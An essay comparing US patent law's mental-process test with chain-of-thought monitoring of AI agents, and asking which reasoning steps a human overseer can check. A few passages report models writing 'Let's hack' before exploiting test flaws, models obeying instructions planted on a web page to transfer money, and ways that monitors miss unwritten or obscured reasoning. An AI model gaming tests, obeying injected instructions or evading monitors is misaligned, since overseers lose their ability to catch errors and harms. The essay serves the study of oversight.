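# Which AI reasoning steps can people check? Patent law's mental-process test and chain-of-thought monitoring

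## Patent claims, chains of thought and the people who check them

Many AI systems write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer a question or take an action. The companies that build these systems search that writing for signs of error or misconduct, and in the end a person, here called the overseer, has to judge whether the reasoning or the resulting action is acceptable. An overseer can confirm some steps just by reading them, but no human reader can confirm others, and it isn't always obvious which are which. US patent courts have tried to draw a similar line, on and off, since at least the early 1950s. They separate steps that a person could perform in the mind from steps that need a machine, and their decisions provide many worked examples.

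Suppose a state welfare office uses an AI agent, a language model that can use software tools and work for a long time without help. The agent's job is to search the records of people in treatment for developmental disabilities or mental illness and find those who qualify for a federal disability benefit but don't receive it. Its written reasoning runs to several hundred steps. In one, it notes that a certain woman's federal record shows no benefit. In another, it concludes that her late father's work history satisfies the legal rule. In a third, it reports comparing 60,000 pairs of names and birth dates and finding 212 probable matches. An official has to sign the resulting list. She can confirm the missing benefit in a minute with the record open, and the point about the father in an afternoon with the regulations. She can confirm very little about the 60,000 comparisons by reading, though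 she might test a sample. She needs some way to sort the steps before she starts checking them. Professional evaluators of AI agents have the same problem. In 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, released a tool called Transect to help evaluators follow an agent's work and pick out what deserves a close look.

### What a patent claim is

Jeffrey Killian applied for a patent on a computerized method of doing the welfare office's task, and his application reached the Federal Circuit, the US appeals court for patent cases. A patent lets its owner exclude others from an invention for a limited time. Its claims define what others may not do. Each claim is a sentence that lists the invention's parts or, for a method, its steps. Anyone who performs all the steps of a claimed method without permission infringes the patent.

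The main patent claim in *In re Killian* (Federal Circuit, 2022) has fourteen lettered steps and fills most of three pages of the opinion. The computer connects to a federal Social Security database and a state database of patients, selects a patient, retrieves the patient's federal record, determines whether the patient receives the benefit and notes the result. If the patient doesn't receive it, a caseworker identifies parents or a spouse and types in their details. The computer then pulls the relatives' records and determines whether the patient is eligible under current law.

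An appeal board inside the US Patent and Trademark Office (USPTO) had already identified four of these steps as essential: selecting a person, determining whether that person gets the benefit, identifying the relatives, and determining eligibility. The board found that a human mind can do all four. It classed the rest as gathering data, displaying results and basic computer operations. The judges agreed that the essential steps were "mental tasks humans routinely do", and Killian got no patent.

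The rule that defeated him is not in the text of the statute. Under Section 101 of the Patent Act, an inventor can patent a new and useful process, machine, manufactured article or composition of matter. The Supreme Court has read exceptions into that section for laws of nature, natural phenomena and abstract ideas. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Patent Law* (2026) gives the example of Einstein, who could not have patented E = mc². Abstract ideas are the hardest of the three to define, and the Federal Circuit concedes that no single rule settles every case. The USPTO's *2019 Revised Patent Subject Matter Eligibility Guidance* (2019), written for its examiners, divides abstract ideas into mathematical concepts, certain methods of organizing human activity, and mental processes. A mental process is a step that a person can perform in the mind or with pen and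 paper.

The usual reason for refusing patents on abstract ideas is pre-emption, the risk that a patent would block others from using the idea. In *Alice Corp. v. CLS Bank Int'l* (2014), the U.S. Supreme Court described such ideas as building blocks of human ingenuity, and whoever owned one could charge for everything built with it. Just Security's *Changing the Story*, an essay on AI and patents, illustrates this with the schoolroom method for adding two-digit numbers: add the ones, carry if the sum reaches ten, add the tens. Even if its inventor had bookkeeping in mind, a patent on the method would also cover taking an average, which begins with addition, and countless other uses the inventor never thought of.

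Courts apply the exceptions through a two-step test, usually named after the *Alice* case. A judge first decides whether the claim, taken as a whole, focuses on a law of nature, a natural phenomenon or an abstract idea. If it doesn't, the claim passes. If it does, the judge looks for an "inventive concept", something further in the claim that turns the bare idea into a particular application of it. Routine additions don't count. The patents in *Alice* covered using a computer as a go-between in financial transactions, to deal with the risk that only one side would pay. The Court held that settling through a third party was an abstract idea and that running it on a generic computer added nothing of substance. Killian's claim failed for much the same reason.

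A mental step makes a claim unpatentable only if it is the focus of the claim, and even then another element may save the claim. This is rare, according to Hattenbach and Snyder (2018) in *Rethinking the Mental Steps Doctrine and Other Barriers to Patentability*. The mental-process exclusion is also heavily used. The patent attorney Borella (2023) found that 63% of the USPTO appeal board's decisions upholding Section 101 refusals in the last two months of 2022 relied on it.

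### Why nobody can own a thought

Courts have said little about why thinking in particular should be unpatentable, even though the rule reaches so far. In 1951 one court called it "self-evident that thought is not patentable", and Collins (2007) complains in *Propertizing Thought* that this was the best justification the courts managed. The Supreme Court gave a slightly better one in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972, reproduced by Digital Law Online), where it wrote that mental processes are among the "basic tools of scientific and technological work". This repeats the building-block argument, which applies to other abstract ideas as well, so legal scholars and advocates have had to supply reasons specific to thinking.

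Their best example is a patent on diagnosing vitamin deficiency. Its claim 13 has only two steps. A doctor tests a patient's body fluid for a raised level of homocysteine, an amino acid, and then correlates a raised level with a lack of either of two B vitamins. The first step can use any test. The second step happens in the doctor's head, and the inventors testified that it "would occur automatically in the mind of any competent physician". Torrance points out in *Neurobiology and Patenting Thought* that patent infringement generally does not depend on intent. A doctor who knew of the correlation and ordered the test for some other purpose could hardly avoid infringing. The Supreme Court agreed to consider whether a doctor could infringe "merely by thinking about the relationship after looking at a test result", but in 2006 it dismissed the case without answering, which left the claim standing.

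Collins thinks claim 13 undermines the basic bargain of patent law, in which an inventor gets control over an activity and in return must publish how the invention works. The public may not perform a patented welding step, for example, but everyone is free to read about it, think about it and explain it to others. When the patented step is thinking about the published information, the inventor takes back what he was supposed to give the public. Others, from quite different political positions, have objected on grounds of civil liberty. When a similar dispute over drug dosing went to the Supreme Court, the ACLU warned in its *Mayo v. Prometheus* brief of a threat to freedom of thought and scientific inquiry. The libertarian Cato Institute (2011) also argued in a brief that freedom of thought was being restricted.

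Borella raises a more practical objection by asking how anyone would detect infringement of a claim that covers only thinking of two small numbers and adding them. Torrance notes in passing that a patent owner may struggle to prove that a mental step took place in a particular mind. This difficulty is a good reason to doubt the value of such patents but a weaker reason to ban them, because a mental step can sometimes be proved by inference. In the homocysteine case, a jury held a testing company liable for inducing doctors to infringe after hearing that the thought follows automatically from the test result.

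Killian's claim required a computer, so nobody could have infringed it by thinking alone. The worry about owning thoughts and the difficulty of detecting them therefore don't quite fit his case. The remaining objections to a claim like his are the fear of pre-emption and a judgment that the computer was doing clerical work a person could have done.

### How a model's reasoning gets onto the page

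A language model's reasoning leaves at least a partial record because of how the model produces text, whereas a doctor's reasoning leaves no record unless she makes one.

The model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words. To produce the next token, it runs the text so far through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on long lists of numbers. The last layer produces a score for every token in the model's vocabulary. Software picks one of the likelier tokens, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Each run through the layers is called a forward pass. An ordinary reader can read the token that results from a forward pass but can't make sense of the numbers inside it.

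A chain of thought is the text a model writes in this way before its final answer or action. Tekofsky (2025), in *What's your AI thinking?*, compares it to a scratch pad where the model can leave notes for itself. Each new pass takes in everything already on the pad, so a result written forty steps ago is available to the current step.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025), a position paper with contributors from several leading AI companies, uses differences in training to explain why developers might trust a model's chain of thought more than its final answer. If a developer simply asks an ordinary chatbot to think out loud, the thinking is under the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as everything else the chatbot writes. Developers train the newer "reasoning models" differently. They reward the model for a correct final answer and mostly leave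 the chain of thought alone, so it can contain things that training has pushed out of the answers, including an intention to misbehave.

A model's chain of thought sometimes reveals why it is about to act. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in a test have written "Let's hack". Others, misled by instructions that an attacker had planted on a web page, have written "I'm transferring money because the website instructed me to". A log of actions would show only the transfer, while the chain of thought also gives the motive and may give it in time for somebody to stop the payment. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) reports that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, presents the practice as a way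 to stop treating advanced AI as a "black box", but warns that technical and commercial pressures could make the reasoning impossible to monitor again.

The first reader of a chain of thought is usually a monitor, which Korbak and colleagues define as an automated system that reads the chain of thought and flags problems. In the earlier work they survey, the monitor was typically a less capable language model, instructed to look for problems but not specially trained to do so. Once the monitor flags a case, the developer's software can block the action or substitute a safer one, or the case can go to a more thorough review. A person fits most naturally at that review, since no staff could read everything a widely used model writes. The overseer will therefore mostly see chains of thought that a monitor has already flagged, and will have to decide whether the alarm was justified.

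Monitoring a chain of thought can fail even when everyone is diligent. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three kinds of failure, any of which could affect the welfare office. The agent might never write down how it chose its 212 matches. It might write this down in a shorthand that neither the official nor another model can easily follow. Or it might state plainly that it skipped half the records, and the monitor might pass the case anyway. The paper treats missing information as the most pressing problem, because a better reader cannot supply what was never written. It adds that recent models can do more without writing anything down, which already casts doubt on whether chain-of-thought monitoring will keep working.

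### Performing a step and verifying it

A patent judge asks whether a person could perform each step, to limit what anyone may own, while an overseer asks whether a person could verify each step, to decide how far to trust the AI system. The UK AI Security Institute also connects oversight to trust, writing that as AI systems take on longer tasks with more autonomy, the quality of oversight "will determine how much we can trust them".

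The ability to perform a step and the ability to check it often go together. An official who can apply the eligibility rule herself can also check the agent's application of it. But she might search for weeks without finding the one misfiled record among 60,000, then confirm it in seconds once the agent points to it. Conversely, she could carry out any one of the agent's comparisons by hand but have no practical way of knowing whether the agent carried out all of them.

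Overestimating what the human mind can do is fairly safe in patent law, at least for the public, but dangerous in oversight. When a court makes this mistake, an inventor loses a patent and the public remains free to use the idea, whereas an overseer who makes it signs off on work that nobody has checked.

The words of a patent claim define the legal right, so a judge who has read them carefully has seen what she must rule on. A chain of thought, by contrast, is evidence of a computation in the model's layers. Korbak and colleagues regard that evidence as incomplete, so an overseer could verify every written step and still miss one that the model never wrote.

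Patent law has two views of which steps are mental, and AI oversight has two views of which steps people can oversee. Under the courts' broad view, the in-principle reading, a step is mental if a person could do it, however slowly. Under the narrower practical reading, a step is mental only if a human mind is equipped to do it in practice. In AI oversight, the monitoring view is that people can oversee a step if the model has to write it down. The verification view is that they can oversee a step if checking it is easier than doing it.

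## The courts' view: a step is mental if a person could do it in principle

Under the in-principle reading, a step is mental if a person could do it, however long it would take and even if nobody would do it by hand in practice. The step still counts as mental when a computer does it. The Federal Circuit has applied the mental-process exclusion this way since 2011, to patents involving credit card fraud, hospital records and computer chips. Courts originally read the exclusion much more narrowly, and patent lawyers still disagree about whether they were right to broaden it.

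### Oil wells and early computers

In *Halliburton v. Walker* (1944), a federal appeals court in California considered a method of using echoes to find the depth of the fluid in an oil well. If the echo from an obstruction known to be 2,000 feet down takes four seconds to return, and the echo from the fluid takes six, the fluid is 3,000 feet down. The court saw the method as little more than putting three known numbers into a simple equation and working out a fourth. It held that these were mental steps and that nobody could patent them, even if they were new.

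Seven years later, the Court of Customs and Patent Appeals, a forerunner of the Federal Circuit that heard appeals from the Patent Office, reached a similar result in *In re Abrams* (1951). In Abrams's method of prospecting for oil, the prospector drilled holes, sealed them, lowered the pressure inside and measured how fast it rose again. Those steps were physical, but Abrams's contribution was comparing the results, which the prospector did mentally.

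In both cases a person actually did the thinking. The patent attorney Robert Sachs (2016), who has written a history of the doctrine, finds the same in *In re Heritage* (1945), a case about coating porous fiber board. A worker coated samples with different amounts of material, tested how well each absorbed sound, and chose one as the model for the rest. The patent described no machine that could make the choice, so the worker had to use judgment.

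Once inventors could describe a computer doing the work, the same court almost eliminated the exclusion. *In re Prater* (1969) concerned a calculation for identifying the gases in a mixture with the least error. The judges remarked that if an inventor discloses a machine that performs the process without human help, the process falls outside the mental-steps exclusion. A few months later, in *In re Bernhart*, they upheld a method for drawing a three-dimensional object from any angle. They wrote that calling the method mental would require them to hold that "a human mind is a digital computer or its equivalent", and they refused. In a 1970 case about synchronizing a radio receiver with a stream of bits, they wrote that they knew of "no way in which the human mind can operate on such signals".

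*In re Musgrave* (1970) went furthest in limiting the mental-steps doctrine. Musgrave's method corrected seismic recordings for delays caused by the soil, and the court held that a process does not become unpatentable merely because a person could also carry out its steps mentally. It proposed asking instead whether the process belonged to the "technological arts". Judge Baldwin, who had written *Prater*, thought this test would cause trouble but agreed that "very little remains" of the doctrine.

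### Converting 53 by hand

The Supreme Court took up the question two years later in *Gottschalk v. Benson* (1972). Gary Benson and Arthur Tabbot, of Bell Telephone Laboratories, had applied for a patent on a way of converting numbers from one computer code to another. In ordinary binary, each place is worth twice the place to its right, so 110101 means 32 + 16 + 4 + 1, or 53. Binary-coded decimal writes each decimal digit separately in four bits. 5 is 0101 and 3 is 0011, so 53 becomes 0101 0011. Binary-coded decimal is easier for people to convert to and from everyday numbers, but ordinary binary is more convenient for calculation.

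One of the two disputed claims mentioned no equipment at all. It set out a procedure that works through the tens digit from right to left. If the bit in a given position is 0, nothing happens. If it is 1, the procedure adds two 1s to the ones digit, the first of them one place to the left of that position and the second three places to the left. Here is the whole conversion for 53:

| Position in the tens digit (0101), from the right | Bit | Amount to add | Running total, starting from 0011 |
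|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1010 | 1101 |
| 2 | 0 | nothing | 1101 |
| 3 | 1 | 101000 | 110101 |
| 4 | 0 | nothing | 110101 |

The method works because the rightmost bit of the tens digit stands for ten, which is 8 + 2, and the third bit from the right stands for forty, which is 32 + 8. In decimal, the running total goes from 3 to 13 to 53. Anyone who can add in binary can do this with pencil and paper in about a minute.

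The Court of Customs and Patent Appeals had allowed the claims. According to Sachs, its judges accepted that a person could do the conversion by hand but thought it "improbable anyone would ever do that", because the process was useful only when done in thousandths or millionths of a second.

The Supreme Court reversed that decision. Justice Douglas described a digital computer as solving a problem by "doing arithmetic as a person would do it by head ...". He wrote that the applicants' procedure took the ordinary steps a human would use, changed their order and the notation, and kept subtotals. A person could do the conversion without a computer, or on a computer with no new machinery.

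*Benson* is the best example for the in-principle reading, because the person and the machine do the same thing. But Douglas also refused the patent because the formula had no substantial practical use except on a digital computer, so a patent would in effect have covered every use of it. This pre-emption argument would defeat the claims even if nobody could do binary arithmetic by hand, so the result does not quite depend on the in-principle reading. The argument is also in tension with the remark about head and hand, since the Court agreed with the lower court that people would in practice do the conversion only by machine.

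In 2007, Collins dated the mental-process doctrine's active period from the 1950s to the early 1970s and thought the courts had abandoned it more than 25 years earlier. The Federal Circuit revived it in 2011.

### Pen and paper

*CyberSource v. Retail Decisions* (2011) concerned a patented method for detecting fraud in online credit card purchases. The method collected information about other purchases made from the same internet address, constructed a "map" of the card numbers used, and used the map to decide whether the new purchase was valid. The Federal Circuit concluded that a person could do all three steps in the mind or with pen and paper. A person could read the earlier purchases in an existing database, and the "map" could be a handwritten list of card numbers. Someone who saw a dozen different cards on the list, all used from one address, would have good reason to suspect fraud.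 The court understood *Benson* to hold that a process a person could do in this way stays unpatentable when a computer performs it.

*Synopsys v. Mentor Graphics* (2016) applied the same approach to a much more technical subject. Chip designers describe in code what a circuit should do, and software translates the description into components. Synopsys owned patents on part of that translation. It argued that engineers used its methods inside computer design tools, on circuits far too complicated to work out by hand. The court gave no weight to how engineers usually worked and looked at what the wording of the claims allowed. The disputed claims did not mention a computer, and a skilled engineer could carry out the steps on a simple circuit with a pencil, so the claims covered work done by hand as well as by software. The court also held that a new abstract idea is still abstract, so the claims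 failed even if the method was new.

Neither argument can defeat a claim that expressly requires a machine. The Federal Circuit has developed different reasoning for those claims.

It began in *CyberSource*, where another claim in the same patent covered a storage medium, such as a disk, holding a program that carried out the fraud check. Nobody can infringe that claim by thinking, but the court considered the underlying invention to be the same mental method.

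*Content Extraction v. Wells Fargo* (2014) concerned patents on scanning paper documents such as checks, recognizing particular information in them and storing it. The patent owner argued that no human mind can read a scanner's stream of bits, which is true. The court answered that the patents in *Alice* had also needed a computer to process streams of bits and were still held invalid. People had always collected, recognized and stored information, and bank clerks had long done so with checks.

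In *FairWarning v. Iatric Systems* (2016), the claims covered software that searched the access logs of medical record systems for signs of snooping. The court thought the software's rules covered the same questions that people investigating misconduct had asked for decades or longer. It rejected the claims even though the human mind could not perform every step.

*PersonalWeb v. Google* (2021) extended this reasoning to hash functions. A hash function takes a file of any length and calculates a short string of characters, called a digest, that will almost certainly change if the file does. PersonalWeb's patents used digests as names for files, so that a computer could find a file, control access to it or delete a duplicate. The arithmetic in a hash function is simple but long and tedious to do by hand. The court compared the scheme to a librarian's use of call numbers and held that it was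 abstract.

In *CyberSource* and *Synopsys*, the judges went through the claimed steps and found that a person could perform them. In the cases about scanners, access logs and digests, they relied more on the fact that people had long done the same sort of job, by whatever means they had. This shift happened gradually, without the court announcing a change of doctrine, and in early 2026 it led to the bluntest statement of the in-principle reading so far.

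### Chip designs and the human mind

Oasis Tooling owned two patents on comparing chip designs. Engineers build chip designs from smaller parts called cells, which often come from different companies and are sometimes written in different programming languages. The design tools of the time could not detect that two cells did the same thing when they were written differently. Oasis sued Siemens and the chip maker GlobalFoundries for infringement. In July 2024 a federal court in Delaware ruled the patents invalid without a trial.

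Claim 14, which the courts took as representative, covers a device with a processor, a memory and several pieces of software. A parser reads a design file and turns it into syntax trees, which are diagrams of how the parts of the file fit together. A "normalizer" splits the file into a header and separate cells and rewrites each cell in a standard form, so that differences with no effect on the circuit matter less. A "digester" calculates a digest, a short string of characters, for each part. A "comparer" checks the digests from one file against those from another, and a "reporter" summarizes the matches and differences. An engineer using the device therefore need not compare two long files line by line.

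The Federal Circuit upheld the ruling on February 26, 2026. In *Oasis Tooling, Inc. v. Siemens Industry Software Inc*, Judge Lourie (2026) described claim 14 as a device for analyzing data to find similarities and differences between chip designs. He wrote that a human mind can perform that function, citing *PersonalWeb*, and that the claim is therefore directed to an abstract idea. He conceded that people cannot "parse, standardize, and digest the data" in the way a computer does, but he called this "immaterial" to whether the claim was eligible for a patent, citing *Content Extraction*.

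At the second step of the *Alice* test, Lourie found no inventive concept in the claim because it used generic computer parts to standardize and compare data. The patent's only detail about the parser, the normalizer and the other components was that program code, combined with a processor and memory, creates them. The court held claim 14 and all the other disputed claims of both patents ineligible.

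Borella called the opinion "self-contradictory" and a "rushed, conclusory exercise". It is short, at six pages, and seems to hold both that a mind can do the work and that a mind can't. These statements are consistent only if they concern different things. An engineer can compare two designs and judge whether they do the same job, which is the function Lourie had in mind, but she can't do it the way the device does. On this view, a step is mental if a person can do the task, even if she can't follow the machine's method. The court labeled the opinion nonprecedential, so later panels of judges don't have to follow it, but the cases it relies on are binding.

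Oasis asked the full Federal Circuit to rehear the case. The Fed Circuit Blog's page *Oasis Tooling, Inc. v. Siemens Industry Software Inc* lists the two questions it raised. The first was whether an inventor can patent the use of a computer to automate a human task by "a distinct process", done in a different and improved way. The second was whether the judges had to consider Oasis's evidence that the claim's combination of elements was not routine. On May 15, 2026, the court refused to rehear the case.

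The company then prepared to petition the Supreme Court. Oasis Tooling's *Application for Extension of Time Within Which to File a Petition* (2026) previews an argument based on *McRO v. Bandai Namco* (2016), a case about software that matched animated characters' lips to recorded speech. Animators had done this by eye, while the software followed explicit rules. The Federal Circuit upheld the patents because the computer reached the result by a different process. Oasis says that its patents do the same for chip designs and that the Federal Circuit's decisions now conflict. Lourie does not discuss *McRO* in his opinion.

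The Supreme Court's docket entry, *Oasis Tooling, Inc., Applicant v. Siemens Industry Software Inc., et al* (2026), shows that Chief Justice Roberts gave Oasis until October 12, 2026 to file its petition. *SCOTUS Denies Two Petitions Challenging Federal Circuit’s Section 101 Analysis* (Brachmann, 2026) reports that the Court denied two petitions about computer-related inventions on November 16. It is unclear whether Oasis had filed by then or whether its petition was one of the two. Defendants normally have thirty days to respond, so a petition filed at the deadline would have been ready for a decision by November 16 only if Siemens and GlobalFoundries had waived their response or hurried it. Other patent owners had also petitioned. IPWatchdog's *Latest Section 101 Cert Petition Before SCOTUS Says CAFC Answered Two-Step Test* (2026) describes one who did so in August, complaining that the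 Federal Circuit used a single observation to answer both halves of the *Alice* test.

A denial would leave the judgment against Oasis in place without endorsing its reasoning. The Supreme Court decided four patent eligibility cases between 2010 and 2014, ending with *Alice* (Bloomberg Law, *Supreme Court’s Patent Drought Leaves Key Debates Unresolved*). The Federal Circuit has had to work out most of the law on mental processes and computers by itself.

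### Why speed doesn't count

The main argument for the in-principle reading is that using a computer makes a mental process faster but doesn't make it a different kind of act. The Federal Circuit has made this point repeatedly. In a 2012 case about life insurance, it held that doing the required calculations "more efficiently via a computer" did not materially change whether they could be patented. In a 2015 case about setting prices online, it held that using a computer to perform routine tasks "more quickly or more accurately" was not enough to make an invention patentable.

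There are good reasons to ignore speed. If speed counted, a procedure that everyone had been free to use for centuries would become patentable as soon as somebody programmed it. Judges would also have to choose an arbitrary number of steps beyond which the work stopped being mental. The welfare official from the earlier example can compare ten pairs of names and birth dates, or a hundred. Sixty thousand would take her months, but the last comparison would be no different from the first.

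The in-principle view has no obvious limit, because everything a digital computer does consists of simple operations that a person could carry out with a pencil. A language model with 100 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) needs very roughly 200 billion additions and multiplications to produce one token. A person doing one every second, without sleep, would need more than 6,000 years. Read literally, the in-principle view makes that a mental process. The Federal Circuit has not read it so literally, and has accepted that some methods, including one for finding a position by GPS, cannot be performed in the mind. But if 6,000 years of arithmetic is too much, then quantity matters at some point, and it is unclear where that point is.

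The other argument is that applicants could otherwise avoid the exclusion by changing the wording of a claim. A patent attorney could write "a processor compares the records" instead of "a person compares the records", or claim a disk with the program on it, as CyberSource did. In *Alice* the Supreme Court repeated an old warning against letting eligibility "depend simply on the draftsman's art". And since hardly anyone now does this kind of work without a computer, a patent on the computer version of an idea would have nearly the same effect as a patent on the idea itself, which is what worried the Court in *Benson*.

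I find it hard to see how any workable exclusion could do without some version of this second argument.

 

### Sachs's objection

Sachs thinks the courts have moved from what he calls the factual form of the doctrine to a fictional form. Under the factual form, a claim failed only if a person had to perform some of its steps in the mind, as in the fiber board case. Under the fictional form, it fails if a person hypothetically could perform them there, even if no one ever has. He dates the change to *Benson*, in which the Solicitor General, who represents the federal government in the Supreme Court, argued that a computer follows the same procedures a human being would. Sachs believes the Court adopted this assumption without good grounds, and he blames aggressive advocacy and the popularity of the idea that the mind is a kind of computer.

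The change affected many patents. Sachs counted 175 federal court decisions that invalidated patents under Section 101 between June 2014, when the Supreme Court decided *Alice*, and late March 2016. About 24% of them relied on mental steps, and those decisions struck down 82 patents. Some of the patents covered business methods, but others covered inventions in microbiology, telecommunications, database security and electronic circuit design, which few people in the 1940s would have regarded as mental processes.

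The best reply is that the words of a patent claim determine what it covers, regardless of what the inventor had in mind. If Synopsys's claims extend to an engineer working with a pencil, Synopsys could sue her, even if no one else in the country works that way. In 1969, the court in *Prater* rejected a method claim, under a different section of the Patent Act, because its words also covered a calculation with pencil and paper, which the applicants did not regard as their invention. So judges were asking what a person could do within the words of a claim before *Benson*. An applicant who doesn't want a claim to cover work done by hand can usually add a computer to it.

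This reply works for *Synopsys*, for the *Benson* claim that mentioned no equipment and for the three-step method in *CyberSource*. It fails for *Oasis*, because nobody can infringe claim 14 without a processor and a memory. To defend that decision, a supporter of the in-principle reading has to rely on the argument about drafting and say that the computer is a token addition. Whether that is true depends on how closely the machine's procedure matches the human one. In *Benson* the match is almost exact, as the conversion of 53 shows. In *Oasis*, an engineer who compares two cells by reading them does not draw syntax trees or calculate digests, so Sachs could fairly say that the human process is a fiction. The court could still have rejected the claim for using generic parts in a routine way, but that is a separate ground that does not depend on what minds can do.

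An overseer who borrowed the in-principle reading would face the same difficulty. Suppose the welfare agent matched its 60,000 pairs of records by calculating digests. If the official could repeat that procedure on a few pairs, however slowly, she could find out whether the agent had made a mistake on them. If she can only match the names by eye, she can compare her answers with the agent's, but when they differ she won't know which step went wrong.

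## The narrower view: a step is mental only if a mind can practically do it

Under the practical reading, a step counts as mental only if a human mind can do it in practice. Rounding a column of figures is mental, but receiving a satellite signal isn't, even if a clerk could do the arithmetic that follows. The US Patent and Trademark Office has told its examiners to apply this test since 2019. A few Federal Circuit decisions support it, though less firmly than the Office's use of them suggests.

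The main argument for the practical reading is that the broad reading has no clear limit. Borella notes that students of computer architecture routinely work through a processor's instructions with pencil and paper, so under that reading all software could count as mental.

The practical reading also fits the civil liberties case for the exclusion, because a patent can restrict what someone thinks only if it covers something she can think.

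AI developers have the most to lose under the broad reading, because they often try to make a machine do what people do in their heads. Hattenbach and Snyder warned in 2018 that judges had developed the revived doctrine mostly in cases about business methods and other fairly simple technology. Inventors and investors were already using those decisions to guess whether they could patent advances in AI.

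### Satellites, packets and moving lips

*SiRF v. International Trade Commission* (2010) concerned methods for calculating a GPS receiver's position. A receiver estimates its distance from several satellites by timing their signals, then calculates its position from those distances. An error in the receiver's clock distorts every distance by the same amount, so the receiver normally has four unknowns to find: three coordinates and the clock error. One of the disputed methods added a fifth, the exact time the signals arrived, which matters because the satellites move nearly four kilometers every second. The method starts with rough guesses at the position and time, then corrects them using the distances and the satellites' known orbits.

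In *SiRF*, the Federal Circuit upheld the claims even though a patient person who already had the distances could do the algebra on paper. The judges reasoned that without a GPS receiver there would be no distances to work from and no receiver to locate. They added that they had seen no evidence that a mind could do the calculations alone. They also distinguished a machine that makes a method possible from one that only delivers the answer sooner, so they agreed with the broad reading on speed.

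Nine years later, the court came closer to a rule about what a mind can do. SRI International, a research institute, had patented a way to detect attacks spread across a network, such as a hacker trying too few passwords on each computer to set off an alarm on any of them. Monitors around the network examine its packets, the small blocks in which data travels, and report suspicious activity to higher-level monitors that combine the reports. A jury found that Cisco had infringed the patent and awarded SRI $23.66 million. Cisco argued on appeal that people could perform the same steps in their minds. The Federal Circuit disagreed in *SRI International, Inc. v. Cisco Systems, Inc.* (2019), where Judge Stoll wrote for the majority that the human mind "is not equipped" to detect intruders this way.

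The Office now relies heavily on that phrase, but Stoll wrote only that the majority "tend to agree" with SRI on the point. She had already upheld the claims for another reason, that they improved how computer networks function.

Judge Lourie, who wrote the *Oasis Tooling* opinion seven years later, dissented. He described the invention as monitoring network security, called that an abstract idea, and saw no specific technique in the claims. He didn't discuss what a mind can do. He and Stoll disagreed mainly about how closely to describe the invention. The level of detail matters because a judge will find that people have always watched for intruders, but that no person has ever read packets and passed reports upward as the monitors do. Much of the dispute between the broad and practical readings is about how closely to describe what was invented.

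*McRO, Inc. v. Bandai Namco Games America Inc.* (Federal Circuit, 2016), the animation case on which Oasis relied, was about a difference in method. Judge Reyna described the older technique. An animator had one computer model of a character's face at rest and others of the face making particular sounds. To blend them, the animator gave each sound a weight, usually between 0 and 1. If a point on the lower lip sits ten millimeters lower in the "ahh" model than at rest, a weight of 0.5 moves it down five millimeters. Animators decided by eye how the face should look at key moments. McRO's method instead applied rules to short runs of consecutive sounds and their timing, so the mouth shape for one sound could depend on the sounds around it.

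The game companies argued that a person could do all this with pencil and paper, and they may have been right. The Federal Circuit upheld the claims without deciding that question. It looked at how animators had worked, found no evidence that they had used rules of this kind, and concluded that the computer performed "a distinct process to automate a task previously performed by humans". This supports the practical reading only in part. The same reasoning would protect an unfamiliar procedure that a person could easily follow, but not a computer that copies the human procedure faster than any human could perform it.

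The three cases therefore involve different obstacles, and an overseer would deal with each differently. In *SiRF* a person lacks the input, in *SRI* she would have to read a machine's traffic as it passed, and in *McRO* people reach the result by a different method. If the welfare official can't see the federal records, somebody can give her access. If there are too many records to read, she can sample them. If the agent matched people by a method no caseworker uses, access and time won't help her much until somebody explains it.

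### The examiner's test

A patent examiner first reads the claim as broadly as its words and the rest of the application reasonably allow. She then asks whether the claim "recites" an abstract idea, meaning that it sets out or describes one. A claim that relies on an abstract idea without reciting it passes. If the claim recites one, she asks whether the claim as a whole puts the idea to practical use, for instance by improving how a computer works. If it doesn't, she looks for an inventive concept. She applies the mental-process test when she asks what the claim recites, so a claim can contain several mental steps and still receive a patent.

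In its 2019 guidance, the Office drew on both readings. It kept the courts' rule that a mental step stays mental when the claim merely adds generic computer parts, but made an exception for steps a mind cannot practically perform. In July 2024 the Office updated the guidance for AI and published three new worked examples.

Borella complains that examiners frequently reject machine learning claims similar to ones the Office has approved. He says they reason that a neural network follows mathematical rules, so a person could follow them too. Kim (2025), the deputy commissioner for patents, addressed the problem on August 4, 2025, in *Reminders on evaluating subject matter eligibility of claims under 35 U.S.C. 101*. Kim told examiners in software-related fields that the mental-process category "is not without limits" and that they should not stretch it to cover uses of AI that a human mind can't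 practically carry out.

Kim also wrote that in close calls, an examiner should reject a claim only if it is more likely than not (more than 50% likely) that the claim is ineligible. Kim presented all this as a reminder of existing policy, and the Office does apply the same standard of proof to every ground of rejection. Even so, Caldwell's *AI Patent Eligibility 2025* (2025) says the memo may lead to better results for applicants.

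The rule gives the inventor the benefit of the doubt, but an overseer has no reason to do the same for an AI system. If the welfare official can't tell whether she can check a step, she should treat it as unchecked.

### Training a network and spotting an intruder

The Office teaches the test through invented claims. Example 39 dates from 2019, and Examples 47 and 48 come from the USPTO's *July 2024 Subject Matter Eligibility Examples* (2024). The Office classifies their main AI steps like this:

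| Step | Example | Classification | The Office's reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a neural network to detect faces | 39 | Not abstract | A mind can't practically do it, and the claim sets out no mathematics |
| Training a network by backpropagation and gradient descent | 47 | Mathematical | The claim names specific calculations |
| Rounding or grouping continuous data | 47 | Mental and mathematical | A person can look at the data and round it |
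| Detecting anomalies in network traffic | 47 | Mental | A person can observe the data and judge it |
| Finding the source address of malicious packets in real time | 47 | Not mental | A mind is not equipped to do it |
| Dropping the packets and blocking the sender | 47 | Not mental | A mind is not equipped to do it |
| Sorting vectors into clusters | 48 | Mental | A person can pick groups of vectors |
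| Synthesizing speech waveforms from the clusters | 48 | Not mental | A mind can't practically do it |

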